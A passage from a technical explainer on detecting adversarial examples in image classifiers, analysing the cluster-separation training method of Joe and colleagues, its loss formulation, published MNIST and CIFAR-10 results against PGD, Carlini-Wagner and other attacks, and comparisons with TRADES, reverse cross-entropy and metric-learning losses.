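Here ℓ measures how well an image fits the centre of its label. The 4 successful attacks now carry as much weight as the other 196 images together, so each counts 49 times as much as any other image. This weighting becomes a problem late in training, when successes are rare and one or two unusual images can determine half of an update. If no attack in the batch succeeds, the first term is 0/0 and the program has to leave it out.

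### The same step with numbers

Suppose there are two classes, with m = 4 and M = 4, so that l = 2. The centres are (4, 4, 0, 0) for class 0 and (0, 0, 4, 4) for class 1. They are 8 apart, and each is 5.66 from the origin. The example uses two images of class 0, and both thresholds are 2.5.

The attack moves the first image to (0.6, 0.4, 3.0, 3.1). Its distance to the wrong centre is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2+1.0^2+0.9^2} = \sqrt{2.33}\approx 1.53$$

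This is below 2.5, so the system would accept the image as class 1. The attack has succeeded, and the image gets the adversarial label, which here is 2. The update pulls it towards (0, 0, 0, 0), which is 4.37 away.

The second image ends up at (2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.5), which is 4.32 from the wrong centre, so the attack has failed. The image keeps label 0, and the update pulls it back towards (4, 4, 0, 0), which is 3.73 away.

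Suppose the clean versions of these images sit at (3.7, 4.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (4.4, 3.8, 0.2, 0.0), with squared distances of 0.23 and 0.24 to their centre. If ℓ is the squared distance, the balanced loss is

$$\frac{19.13}{1}+\frac{13.90+0.23+0.24}{3}\approx 19.13+4.79 = 23.92$$

Most of it comes from the one successful attack. The next step will attack both clean images again with the updated encoder and may sort them differently.

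### An image at the adversarial centre counts as a failed attack

The relabelling rules can work against the encoder's training once it has succeeded, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the attack on the first image now ends at (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), almost exactly at the adversarial centre. Its distance to the wrong centre is about 5.5, far above the threshold of 2.5, so the attack has failed by the definition above. The image therefore gets label 0, and the next update pulls it away from the adversarial cluster and back to class 0.

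So training pulls images towards the adversarial cluster only if they are not yet in it. The second image in the worked example shows this. At (2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.5), it is slightly closer to the origin than to its own class centre (3.62 against 3.73), and the detector would reject it, yet training pulls it towards class 0.

Joe and colleagues describe training as complete when the number of successful attacks stops falling. If that number reached zero, every altered image would carry its true label and the method would have become adversarial training. In practice some attacks keep succeeding, so the origin stays in use. The printed rules amount to adversarial training that also pushes dangerous images out of the wrong class, rather than training that steadily adds members to a settled adversarial cluster.

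Joe and colleagues argue that an encoder which gathers adversarial examples at one centre, the origin, has captured properties that these examples share in the input. The encoder might instead learn different warning signs for different images and map all of them to the origin because it was trained to do so for every image labelled adversarial.

### Likelihood or log-likelihood

Implementers have to settle what ℓ is, and the paper's formulas are a poor guide. They present training as maximizing a likelihood. Once each image has a known label, only one Gaussian in the mixture matters for it, and up to a constant factor the printed objective is

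$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_{(x,y)} e^{-\frac12\lVert H(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2}$$

This sums the likelihoods of the individual images. The likelihood of a dataset is their product, so the usual practice is to sum their logarithms.

The difference matters because it changes how strongly training pulls an image's representation towards its assigned centre. Let d be the distance between the two. The gradient of the printed objective has magnitude d·e^(−d²/2), which nearly vanishes when d is large. The log-likelihood is −d²/2 plus a constant, so its gradient has magnitude d.

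| Distance d to the assigned centre | Pull with summed likelihoods | Pull with log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2.50 | 0.11 | 2.50 |
| 3.73 (the failed attack above) | 0.0036 | 3.73 |
| 4.37 (the successful attack above) | 0.0003 | 4.37 |
| 5.66 (from the origin to a class centre) | 0.0000006 | 5.66 |

In the last row, the factor e^(−d²/2) is about e^(−16), or one nine-millionth. An untrained encoder may well produce vectors close to the origin, and training with M = 4 would then exert almost no pull on the clean images towards their classes.

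Joe and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. This would help if all gradients were equally small, but within a batch, an image at distance 1 would still contribute a gradient almost a million times as large as one at 5.66. A small M would avoid the problem, since the two versions behave alike at a distance of 1. However, the clouds would then overlap unless the encoder made them much tighter than in the model.

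Two details suggest that the actual program used a distance. The text describes the objective as minimizing the distance between each representation and its target centre. The pseudocode, unlike the text, has an instruction to *minimize* L_fix, which is correct for a sum of distances but would drive every image away from its own centre if L_fix were a sum of likelihoods. Neither detail shows whether the distances were squared.

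The program itself would settle the matter. Byunggill Joe's academic home page lists the paper under the name ARCLU, as a submission to a security journal, but has no link to code, and a search for a public repository found none. The safest reading is the log-likelihood, which gives

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_S|}\sum_{x\in D_S}\lVert H(x)\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_F\cup D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_F\cup D}\lVert H(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2$$

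The first term is the squared length of the representation because the adversarial centre is the origin. With squared distances, a few images far from their centres can dominate the average. The unsquared distance, which Joe and colleagues minimized in their MNIST experiment, is a reasonable alternative because its gradient has the same magnitude at every distance.

### Published settings and remaining gaps

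Joe and colleagues used the following settings, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack settings follow those of Mądry and colleagues.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε (L-infinity) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Attack steps | 40 | 20 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 50 | 70 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.001 |

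The attack accounts for most of the computation. On CIFAR-10, each clean image requires 20 gradients for the attack and two for the update, one for the image and one for its altered copy. The total is 22, compared with one in ordinary training. Adversarial training with the same attack takes about as much computation as this method.

On MNIST, the attack has little room for error. It needs 30 steps in one direction to move a pixel by the full 0.3, and each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo. If more than 5 of the 40 steps go the wrong way, the pixel cannot reach the limit. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs only 5 of its 20 steps to reach the limit.

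The pseudocode needs three repairs besides the choice of loss:

- Its counter stops after 50 or 70 mini-batches, although the text speaks of epochs. There should be an inner loop over all the batches in an epoch.
- It draws the failed attacks from the whole training set instead of the current batch. Taken literally, every step would attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.
- It uses the thresholds τ to decide which attacks succeed, but has no line that sets them. The encoder changes throughout training, so the program should recompute the thresholds from clean images at regular intervals.

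The thresholds can be too loose at the start of training. If an untrained encoder places every image near the origin, each image is about M√l from every class centre, and a threshold at 1% FPR will be at least about that large. Class centres are only M√(2l) apart, so the regions that the detector accepts for different classes overlap. Almost any altered image would then count as a successful attack, even if its nearest centre were still the right one, and training would teach the encoder to map it to the origin. Training on clean images alone for the first few epochs should prevent this, as should a stricter definition of success that also requires the nearest centre to be a wrong one.

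The training attack determines which images the encoder places in the adversarial cluster, and this encoder is trained on only one attack, with one norm and one perturbation limit. Later researchers have tried to train detectors without adversarial examples. One such detector, in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), adds auxiliary networks that refine a classifier's features.

### Is a density safer than an extra class?

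Giving adversarial examples a label of their own was not new in 2020. Earlier detectors had added an extra output to an ordinary softmax classifier, or a second network that answers "clean" or "adversarial", and informed attackers had beaten them. Joe and colleagues blame the kind of probability that these detectors compute. A classifier of this sort estimates

$$p(y_j\mid x)=\frac{p(x,y_j)}{\sum_i p(x,y_i)}$$

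which depends only on how the classes compare with one another. Suppose an input is wildly unlike anything in the data, with a joint density of 10⁻²⁰ for "clean" and 10⁻²⁴ for "adversarial". The classifier will call it clean with 99.99% confidence. A detector that looks at the density itself would reject it. Lee and colleagues had made a similar complaint about softmax classifiers, which are often highly confident about abnormal inputs.

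A softmax can give a class high probability even when the representation is far from every centre. In the worked example, the representation (9, 9, 0, 0) is 7.07 from the centre of class 0, 12.7 from the adversarial centre and 13.9 from the centre of class 1. A softmax over the three Gaussians gives class 0 a probability only about e^(−56) below 1, because the term ‖z‖² is the same for every class and cancels. The distance rule keeps this term and rejects the point, since 7.07 is above the threshold of 2.5.

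Rejection by distance also gives the attacker a smaller region to aim for. With the softmax, an attack succeeds wherever the wrong class is more probable than the others. The distance rule requires the encoded input to be within 2.5 of the wrong class's centre. For a given encoder, that ball lies entirely inside the region where the softmax attack succeeds, because the boundary with the adversarial cluster is 2.83 from the centre.

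Joe and colleagues also write that their detector does not suffer from this problem against adaptive attackers, but their argument fails because an informed attacker has no reason to aim for (9, 9, 0, 0). The attacker can use gradient descent to lower the distance to a wrong centre, since that distance is a differentiable function of the image. The training procedure does this at every step. The point (0.6, 0.4, 3.0, 3.1) in the worked example has a high density under the wrong class, so the detector accepts it. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the kernel density detector in this way, and Joe and colleagues cite a later attack that defeated a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. They attribute such failures to overlapping clusters, which implies that a density score alone is not enough. Any extra protection has to come from training the encoder against attacks.

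The argument has a gap even without an attacker. The objection to softmax classifiers concerns p(x, y), the density of the image, but the detector computes p(z, y), the density of its representation. An encoder compresses the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into a vector that is usually much shorter, so many images share each vector. Some of these images may not look like any recognizable object, so a representation in the middle of the truck cluster does not show that the image is a likely picture of a truck.

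An earlier paper, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2019), tried to close this gap. It also arranged representations in Gaussian clusters, but added a decoder that turns a representation back into an image, which the detector can compare with the input. If an altered image of a ship is placed in the truck cluster, the decoder should produce something like a truck, and the mismatch reveals the attack. Joe and colleagues object that reconstruction error works poorly on complex images such as those in CIFAR-10, and they dropped the decoder, so their detector has no check on the image itself.

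The distinction between densities and classifiers is also less sharp than the argument requires. Yin and colleagues (2020), in *GAT*, trained one binary classifier per class to tell clean images of that class from altered images of the others. They then interpreted each classifier as an unnormalized density model, one whose values rank images by likelihood without adding up to 1. The reason is that an ideal binary classifier, trained on equal numbers of both kinds, has the score

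$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{clean})}{p(x\mid\text{altered})}$$

before the final step that turns it into a probability. Where the density of altered images is roughly constant, this score rises and falls with the log-density of clean ones. A threshold on it then does much the same job as a threshold on a density, although the training was purely discriminative.

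## What cluster separation gained in the original tests

Joe and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. On CIFAR-10, giving successful attacks their own cluster made the detector harder to fool in every PGD test. On MNIST, it helped against some attacks and hurt against others.

### The attacks

Most of the tests used adaptive PGD, which for cluster separation is the attack used in its training, but with 1,000 steps instead of 40 on MNIST or 20 on CIFAR-10. Joe and colleagues chose 1,000 after finding that the success ratio levelled off earlier. They also tried three to eight step sizes on each defence and kept the result that was worst for the defence. They ran the attack under four norms, with and without a chosen target class, which gave ten PGD tests per dataset.

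The original tests also used six other attacks. Three were FGSM, a transfer attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner had run this last attack, which searches for a small change to the input, against ten detectors. NES and the boundary attack only query the model, with NES using its scores and the boundary attack using only its labels. The sixth was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which works like PGD except that each step also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

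### The competing defences

Joe and colleagues tested four existing detectors: the LID score, the Mahalanobis distance, the Gaussian mixture autoencoder of Ghosh, Losalka and Black, and feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's predictions before and after smoothing the image with a median filter. On CIFAR-10, these detectors did little to stop the adaptive PGD attack, which had an ASR-1 of at least 0.95 against all four under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms.

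This comparison somewhat favours cluster separation. The tests used the LID score without the small classifier meant to take it as input, and they used re-implementations of the autoencoder and feature squeezing. The autoencoder labelled only 61% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The one exception to the pattern was untargeted PGD when the attacker could change only 20 colour values but by any amount. Its ASR-1 was 0.52 against feature squeezing and 0.53 against cluster separation. Feature squeezing's median filter suits this kind of attack because it removes isolated odd pixels.

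Adversarial training was a more serious competitor. Joe and colleagues took the published networks of Mądry and colleagues and those of TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES adds a loss term that keeps the predictions for a clean image and its altered copy similar. Joe and colleagues turned both sets of networks into detectors by rejecting images whose top class probability was low.

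The most informative comparison is with what Joe and colleagues call L-Ben, a version of the method without its central idea. L-Ben has the same architecture and rejects images by the same distance rule, but during training every altered image keeps its true class, whether or not the attack succeeded, so there is no adversarial cluster. This comparison is an ablation, a test of what one component contributes.

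### Results at the training limit and beyond it

The table gives clean accuracy and the ASR-1 of untargeted adaptive PGD. Training for cluster separation used L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

| | Cluster separation | L-Ben | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST**, clean accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
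| L-infinity 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| **CIFAR-10**, clean accuracy | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| L-infinity 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| L2 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| L1 50 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Cluster separation does better than TRADES when the attacker makes changes larger than the limit used in training, or changes of another kind, but it is no better at that limit. On MNIST, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the ASR-1 against TRADES from 0.01 to 0.95, but only to 0.51 against cluster separation.

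On CIFAR-10, all four defences did worst against attacks with an L1 limit of 50, perhaps because that limit is loose. No colour value can change by more than 1, so any change to 20 values has an L1 size of at most 20. An attacker with the L1 limit of 50 can make any change that the L0 limit of 20 allows, and many others.

ASR-1 ignores images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. The next table therefore estimates how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each system both labels correctly when clean and protects under attack. The estimates assume that the detector rejects 1% of the correctly labelled clean images.

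| Untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 | Cluster separation | L-Ben | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 | 499 | 388 | 482 | 493 |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 324 | 95 | 172 | 148 |
| L1 50 | 233 | 52 | 17 | 8 |

Three of the systems score nearly the same in the first row. Joe and colleagues report one figure per test and no spread over repeated training runs, so a gap of 6 or 17 images could easily close or reverse with another run. Another run is unlikely to do the same to the larger gaps in the other two rows. Even so, an attacker limited to L-infinity changes of 0.06 defeats cluster separation on most of the images it would otherwise handle correctly.

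When the attacker needs a particular wrong label, adversarial training does better than cluster separation at the training limit. Under targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, ASR-1 was 0.11 for TRADES, 0.15 for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and 0.19 for cluster separation. At a limit of 0.06, cluster separation again had the lowest ASR-1, at 0.32, compared with 0.49 for TRADES and 0.57 for the Mądry network.

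### How much of the gain comes from the adversarial cluster

On CIFAR-10, cluster separation had a lower ASR-1 than L-Ben in all ten PGD tests, by 0.07 to 0.30. L-Ben's clean accuracy was three points higher, but this does not make up for its weaker protection in any of the tests.

L-Ben also helps to explain the full method's advantage over adversarial training. At the L-infinity limit of 0.06, L-Ben had an ASR-1 of 0.89, which was worse than the 0.80 of Mądry and colleagues' network. The distance rule and the fixed centres therefore do not account for the full method's 0.61, so something in how it treats successful attacks must.

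One possible reason for the gain is that cluster separation gives the encoder an easier task. A successful attack leaves an image near a wrong centre. L-Ben has to bring the image back to its true class, about M√(2l) away, while cluster separation only has to bring it to the origin, M√l away. That is enough for detection, since the detector rejects anything far from all the class centres.

Joe and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller overlap between clean and adversarial clusters. The ablation supports this indirectly, since it measures how often attacks succeed but not how much the clusters overlap.

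L-Ben may also differ from the full method in more than its labels. The full method gives successful attacks extra weight in the loss, but the description of L-Ben mentions only the relabelling. If L-Ben also dropped this weighting, part of the difference in results may come from the weighting. A third version, with true labels and the extra weight, would separate the two effects.

### Where the adversarial cluster does worse

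On MNIST, cluster separation beat L-Ben in seven of the ten PGD tests, losing both L0 tests and the untargeted L1 test. The table shows the untargeted results from those three tests alongside a PGD test and a Carlini-Wagner test that share an L2 limit.

| Untargeted attack on MNIST | Measure | Cluster separation | L-Ben | TRADES | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L0 25 | ASR-1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
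| PGD, L1 15 | ASR-1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| PGD, L2 2.0 | ASR-2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 2.0 | ASR-2 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The L0 result may reflect the training attack. The encoder saw only small changes spread over the whole image, and it may have learned to recognise those, which look quite different from 25 strongly altered pixels. But the same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10, where cluster separation beat L-Ben under L0 by 0.53 to 0.60. Joe and colleagues mention the exceptions without explaining them.

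The last two rows matter more, because the attacker has the same L2 limit in both. L-Ben has an ASR-2 of 0.17 under either attack. For cluster separation, ASR-2 rises from 0.05 under PGD to 0.57 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is no better than for a classifier with no defence. PGD must have failed on at least nine in ten of the images for which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded, despite using 1,000 steps and the best of several step sizes. The low PGD figure was therefore a poor measure of how many adversarial examples could get past the detector.

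Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the Carlini-Wagner attack is more powerful against their detector on MNIST. They argue that the detector's AUC-based score of 0.93 still shows it is effective, but L-Ben scored 0.97 and TRADES 0.99 in the same test.

MIM points in the same direction, though less dramatically. The next table compares it with PGD at the larger L-infinity limits.

| Untargeted attack | Cluster separation | L-Ben | TRADES |
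|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.4, PGD, ASR-2 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| MNIST 0.4, MIM, ASR-2 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 0.06, PGD, ASR-5 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 0.06, MIM, ASR-5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Against cluster separation, the momentum attack had a higher success ratio than PGD, by 0.17 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10. Against the other two defences, it added at most 0.03, and on MNIST it did worse than PGD. Comparisons based on PGD alone therefore favour cluster separation. It is fairer to judge each defence by the attack that was worse for it. Cluster separation then still leads L-Ben by 0.49 to 0.69 on MNIST and by 0.68 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10.

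On CIFAR-10, cluster separation still did best against the Carlini-Wagner attack. With an L2 limit of 1.0, its ASR-2 was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for TRADES and 0.69 for L-Ben. The evidence for an adversarial cluster is therefore much more consistent on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST.

FGSM succeeded on at most 1% of images against cluster separation and L-Ben at the thresholds tested, probably because a single large step rarely lands inside the small region around a wrong centre. TRADES did much worse against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with an ASR-5 of 0.43 at the L-infinity limit of 0.06. Transfer and boundary attacks had an ASR-1 of at most 0.05 against cluster separation, L-Ben and both adversarially trained networks. NES was more effective, and at the L-infinity limit of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 its ASR-1 was 0.43 for cluster separation, between 0.46 and 0.47 for the two adversarially trained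 networks, and 0.55 for L-Ben. With an L2 limit of 1.0, the gap was smaller, at 0.37 for cluster separation and 0.40 for L-Ben. Joe and colleagues also used these attacks to check whether their detector merely hides its gradients.

### More false alarms buy little on CIFAR-10

An operator who finds an ASR-1 of 0.61 too high can tighten the threshold, which also rejects more clean images. On MNIST this works well against PGD. At the L-infinity limit of 0.4, PGD's success ratio against cluster separation falls from 0.51 at 1% FPR to 0.32 at 2% and 0.09 at 5%.

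On CIFAR-10, raising the false positive rate (FPR) barely reduces the attacker's success ratio. At the perturbation limit of 0.06, the ratio is 0.61 at 1% FPR, 0.58 at 5% and 0.56 at 10%, so wrongly rejecting ten times as many clean images lowers it by only 5 points. Under the L2 norm, the ratio falls somewhat more, from 0.48 to 0.34 over the same range.

The reason must be that few attacked images lie near the threshold. PGD keeps reducing an image's distance to the wrong centre after it crosses the threshold, and can bring it closer to that centre than most clean images of the class. To reject such an image, the detector would have to reject those clean images too.

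### Why a lower ASR-1 can come with a worse EROC

The same pattern explains an apparent contradiction in the results. Joe and colleagues call their weighted average of the per-class AUCs EROC, the expected ROC AUC. The weights depend on where the attacked images end up:

$$\text{EROC} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_i\,\text{AUC}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{attacked images classified as } i}{\text{all attacked images}}$$

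Suppose 70% of the attacked images are classified as trucks, where the AUC is 0.50, and 30% as ships, where it is 0.90. EROC is then 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.70. An attack that pushes more images into the class with the lowest AUC therefore lowers the score.

By this measure, both adversarially trained networks beat cluster separation in nine of the ten PGD tests on CIFAR-10. Under untargeted PGD with a limit of 0.06, TRADES has the worse ASR-1 (0.82 against 0.61) but the better EROC (0.68 against 0.42).

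A simplified example shows how both can be true. Take 100 attacked images and two detectors.

- With detector A, 61 of the images look less suspicious than every clean image and 39 look more suspicious than every clean image. The attacker succeeds on 61, so ASR-1 is 0.61. A random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one 39% of the time, so the AUC is 0.39.
- With detector B, 82 of the images look more suspicious than 60% of clean images, and 18 look more suspicious than all of them. At 1% FPR the attacker succeeds on 82. The AUC, however, is 0.82 × 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.67.

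These figures are close to the reported ones for cluster separation and TRADES. Detector B ranks attacked images better overall, but it has to reject 40% of clean images to catch the 82 attacked ones. The real TRADES detector starts to improve at a lower false positive rate (FPR) than Detector B, but the attack's success ratio against it at 10% FPR is still 0.72, compared with 0.56 for cluster separation. Cluster separation is therefore the better choice against this attack for anyone who can reject at most 10% of clean images.

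At the training limit of 0.03, both defences have an ASR-1 of 0.40, but TRADES has an EROC of 0.91 and cluster separation has one of 0.69. As an AUC, the EROC equals one minus the share of attacked images accepted, averaged over all possible false positive rates. TRADES therefore accepts about 9% of attacked images on average, and cluster separation about 31%. If the operator tolerates more false alarms, TRADES is likely to accept fewer attacked images than cluster separation.

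EROC can also mislead badly on its own. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.47 at the limit of 0.06, higher than cluster separation did, although every attack on it succeeded even at 10% FPR.

### The headline gains of 45% and 27%

Joe and colleagues summarize their results as an improvement in worst-case ASR-1 of 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10 over existing detectors and robust classifiers. They do not say which defence they used as the baseline. The figures fit a relative reduction against the network of Mądry and colleagues:

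$$\frac{0.94-0.51}{0.94}\approx 45.7\%, \qquad \frac{0.98-0.72}{0.98}\approx 26.5\%$$

The absolute reductions are 43 percentage points at the L-infinity limit of 0.4 on MNIST and 26 percentage points at the L1 limit of 50 on CIFAR-10. Cluster separation was not trained at either limit. At the L-infinity limits used in its training, its advantage over TRADES is zero.

The reductions are 40% and 23% against L-Ben, whose worst cases were 0.85 and 0.94. These are better estimates of what the adversarial cluster adds, because the two methods use the same architecture and detection rule.

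The "worst case" is also only the worst of the PGD tests. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack had an ASR-2 of 0.57 against cluster separation. Its ASR-1 is almost certainly no lower, since a looser threshold lets more attacked images through. With 0.57 as the worst case, the MNIST reduction is at most about 39% relative to the network of Mądry and colleagues and 33% relative to L-Ben.

### No independent test so far

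All of these figures come from the method's designers. A limited search found no independent re-evaluation and no later paper that used cluster separation as a baseline, although either may exist. Tramèr revisited 14 published detectors, but he examined what their claimed results would imply for robust classification. This takes the reported numbers as given and cannot replace testing the detectors with a new attack.

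There is also no sign of a peer-reviewed version. In August 2025, Joe's record in the computer science bibliography dblp listed the paper only as a 2020 preprint. Joe's home page lists it as submitted to a journal, but that may be out of date, since the newest entries there are from 2022.

The most useful new test would be to run MIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack on all four trained defences at 1% FPR. The paper reports results for these two attacks only at looser thresholds and leaves out the network of Mądry and colleagues, which appears to be the baseline for its main gains.

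## Choosing a loss: compact clean classes or contrast with adversarial examples

Cluster separation trains on adversarial examples and sends the successful ones to a centre of their own. Other losses for shaping the representation differ in whether they train only on clean images or also on adversarial examples, and in what they pull together and push apart. The latter determines whether an attacked image ends up near its true class, near other attacked images, or wherever the attack leaves it.

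Training on clean images alone takes much less computation, since most of the computation in cluster separation goes into generating the attacks. But the encoder is then trained without any attacked images, so a detector built on it relies on an assumption about where their features will lie.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy, −log f_y(x), depends only on the probability of the true class. It makes no difference how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a loss that makes this division even, called reverse cross-entropy (RCE):

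$$L_{\text{RCE}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\neq y}\log f_i(x)$$

The loss is lowest when the true class has probability zero and each wrong class has probability 1/(k − 1). Training therefore produces a classifier that ranks the true class last. Negating all the scores before the softmax puts the true class first and keeps the wrong classes equally likely.

Suppose there are three classes and class 0 is correct. A network with scores (−4, 2, 2) has an RCE of 0.694, almost the minimum. Flipping the signs of these scores gives probabilities of 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Scores of (−4, 3, 1) give probabilities of 0.992, 0.001 and 0.007 after the flip, which is nearly as confident, but their RCE is 1.13. Ordinary cross-entropy on the flipped scores is 0.005 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, so it hardly distinguishes them.

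If a classifier gives all the wrong classes equal scores, the clean images of each class lie in a thin region of representation space. With three classes and two-dimensional representations, this region is a half-line. Pang and colleagues assume that an attack will take the shortest route across the class boundary, which leaves the half-line. A kernel density detector, which accepts only points close to clean ones, should then catch the attack. To avoid detection, the attacker has to follow the half-line until it meets the boundary, which is usually a longer route.

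The region is less thin when there are more classes and longer representations. With ten classes, the nine wrong classes must have equal scores, which gives eight equations. If the representation has 64 numbers, 56 dimensions remain, and the loss does not determine where the clean images lie within them.

Training with reverse cross-entropy barely affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 (a standard image network) trained this way had an error of 7.0%, compared with 7.1% after ordinary training. The next table gives the AUC of the kernel density detector on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignores the detector.

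| Attack | Ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| BIM (an early iterative form of FGSM) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| JSMA (changes few values) | 0.858 | 0.954 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.754 | 0.918 |

The largest gain is against the last attack, which pushes images deep into the wrong class.

Pang and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, using the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack made for density detectors. This attack tries to give the altered image a higher density than half of the training images. It reached that density for nearly every image when the network had ordinary training. When the network was trained with reverse cross-entropy, the attack fell short for 77% of images on MNIST but only 12% on CIFAR-10.

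On CIFAR-10 the attacker did have to make larger changes, with the average change per colour value rising from 1.26 to 3.89 on the 0–255 scale. With values scaled from 0 to 1, this is a rise in L2 size from 0.27 to 0.85, which is still below the limit of 1.0 that Joe and colleagues allowed. Pang and colleagues argue that these images are not strictly adversarial examples because the noise in them is visible.

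The 77% on MNIST overstates the protection. A detector that rejects 1% of clean images accepts any image whose density is above the 1st percentile for clean images. An altered image at the 30th percentile would count as a failed attack in this test, yet the detector would accept it. The assumption about where adversarial examples fall works well against attackers who ignore the detector, but on CIFAR-10 it does little more than make evasion harder for attackers who target the detector.

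### Spreading the classes and limiting sensitivity

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which Pang proposed with other co-authors in 2020, fixes the position of each class, which reverse cross-entropy does not do. Training minimizes ½‖H(x) − μ_y‖² on clean images, where the class centres μ_y all have length C and are spread as far apart as possible. For k classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is then −1/(k − 1). With ten classes, the centres are 1.49C apart, only about 5% farther than the perpendicular centres of cluster separation would be at the same length (1.41C).

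This loss has the same form as the clean-image part of cluster separation with squared distances. It has no term for altered images, so a detector based on distance to the centre works only if attacks don't move an image's features close to the centre of the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise for exactly that, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated the defence in 2020 with an adaptive attack.

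Distance between classes can also be misleading. Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, argue that it has to be compared with how strongly the encoder reacts to changes in the image. They derive an approximate lower bound on the change δ that an attacker needs:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{\lVert J(x)\rVert}$$

Here η is the smallest distance between the representations of two images from different classes. J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the image, and its norm limits how far the representation moves per unit of change in the image.

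Suppose the closest representations of two classes are 8 apart and the Jacobian has a norm of 4. An attacker must then change the input by at least 2. If training multiplies all representations by ten, the distance becomes 80 and the norm becomes 40, so the bound is still 2. Stretching the whole space can therefore satisfy a loss that only pushes classes apart, but it adds no protection.

Rozenberg and colleagues train on pairs of clean images x₁ and x₂, with representations z₁ and z₂, and minimize

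$$L_{\text{CE}}(x_1)+L_{\text{CE}}(x_2)+\big(\mathbf{1}[y_1=y_2]-\cos(z_1,z_2)\big)^2+V+0.01\big(\lVert J(x_1)\rVert+\lVert J(x_2)\rVert\big)$$

The cosine term aligns representations of the same class and makes those of different classes perpendicular. V measures the spread of each class around its mean, and the last term limits how much the encoder's output changes when its input changes slightly. Together, these terms are meant to maximize the penetration distortion, the smallest input change that fools the network.

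They concede that the bound is approximate and gives no guarantee. It treats the encoder as linear around x, and it assumes that the attacked image must move as far as the nearest image of another class. But the image only has to cross the boundary between the classes to change the label. If the boundary is halfway, the attacker in the example needs a change of 1 instead of 2.

A detector makes the assumption more reasonable because the attacker must also get close to the wrong cluster. If the detector accepts only points within 2.5 of a wrong-class image that is 8 away, the representation has to move at least 5.5, which takes a change of about 1.4. This is one reason to want compact classes for detection. The calculation still depends on the linear approximation.

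The method works best when attacks move inputs into neighbouring classes. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Rozenberg and colleagues found that the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack often turned trucks into automobiles and dogs into cats, the pairs of classes whose clusters were closest together. Moving close clusters apart should help against such attacks, but an attacker who wants a particular class may not be aiming for the nearest one.

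Their main tests measured how often the network labelled attacked images correctly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They ran PGD for only 10 steps, while Joe and colleagues used 1,000. This is a weak test for a network trained to have a small Jacobian, because such training can make gradients hard for an attack to follow while leaving the adversarial examples in place.

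### Triplet and contrastive losses

If the training data include adversarial examples, the loss can also control where their features lie. Two common losses do this by comparing images with one another instead of with fixed centres.

The triplet loss takes an anchor a, a positive example p that should lie close to it, and a negative example n that should lie further away. *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that learn distances, gives the general form, which for one triplet is

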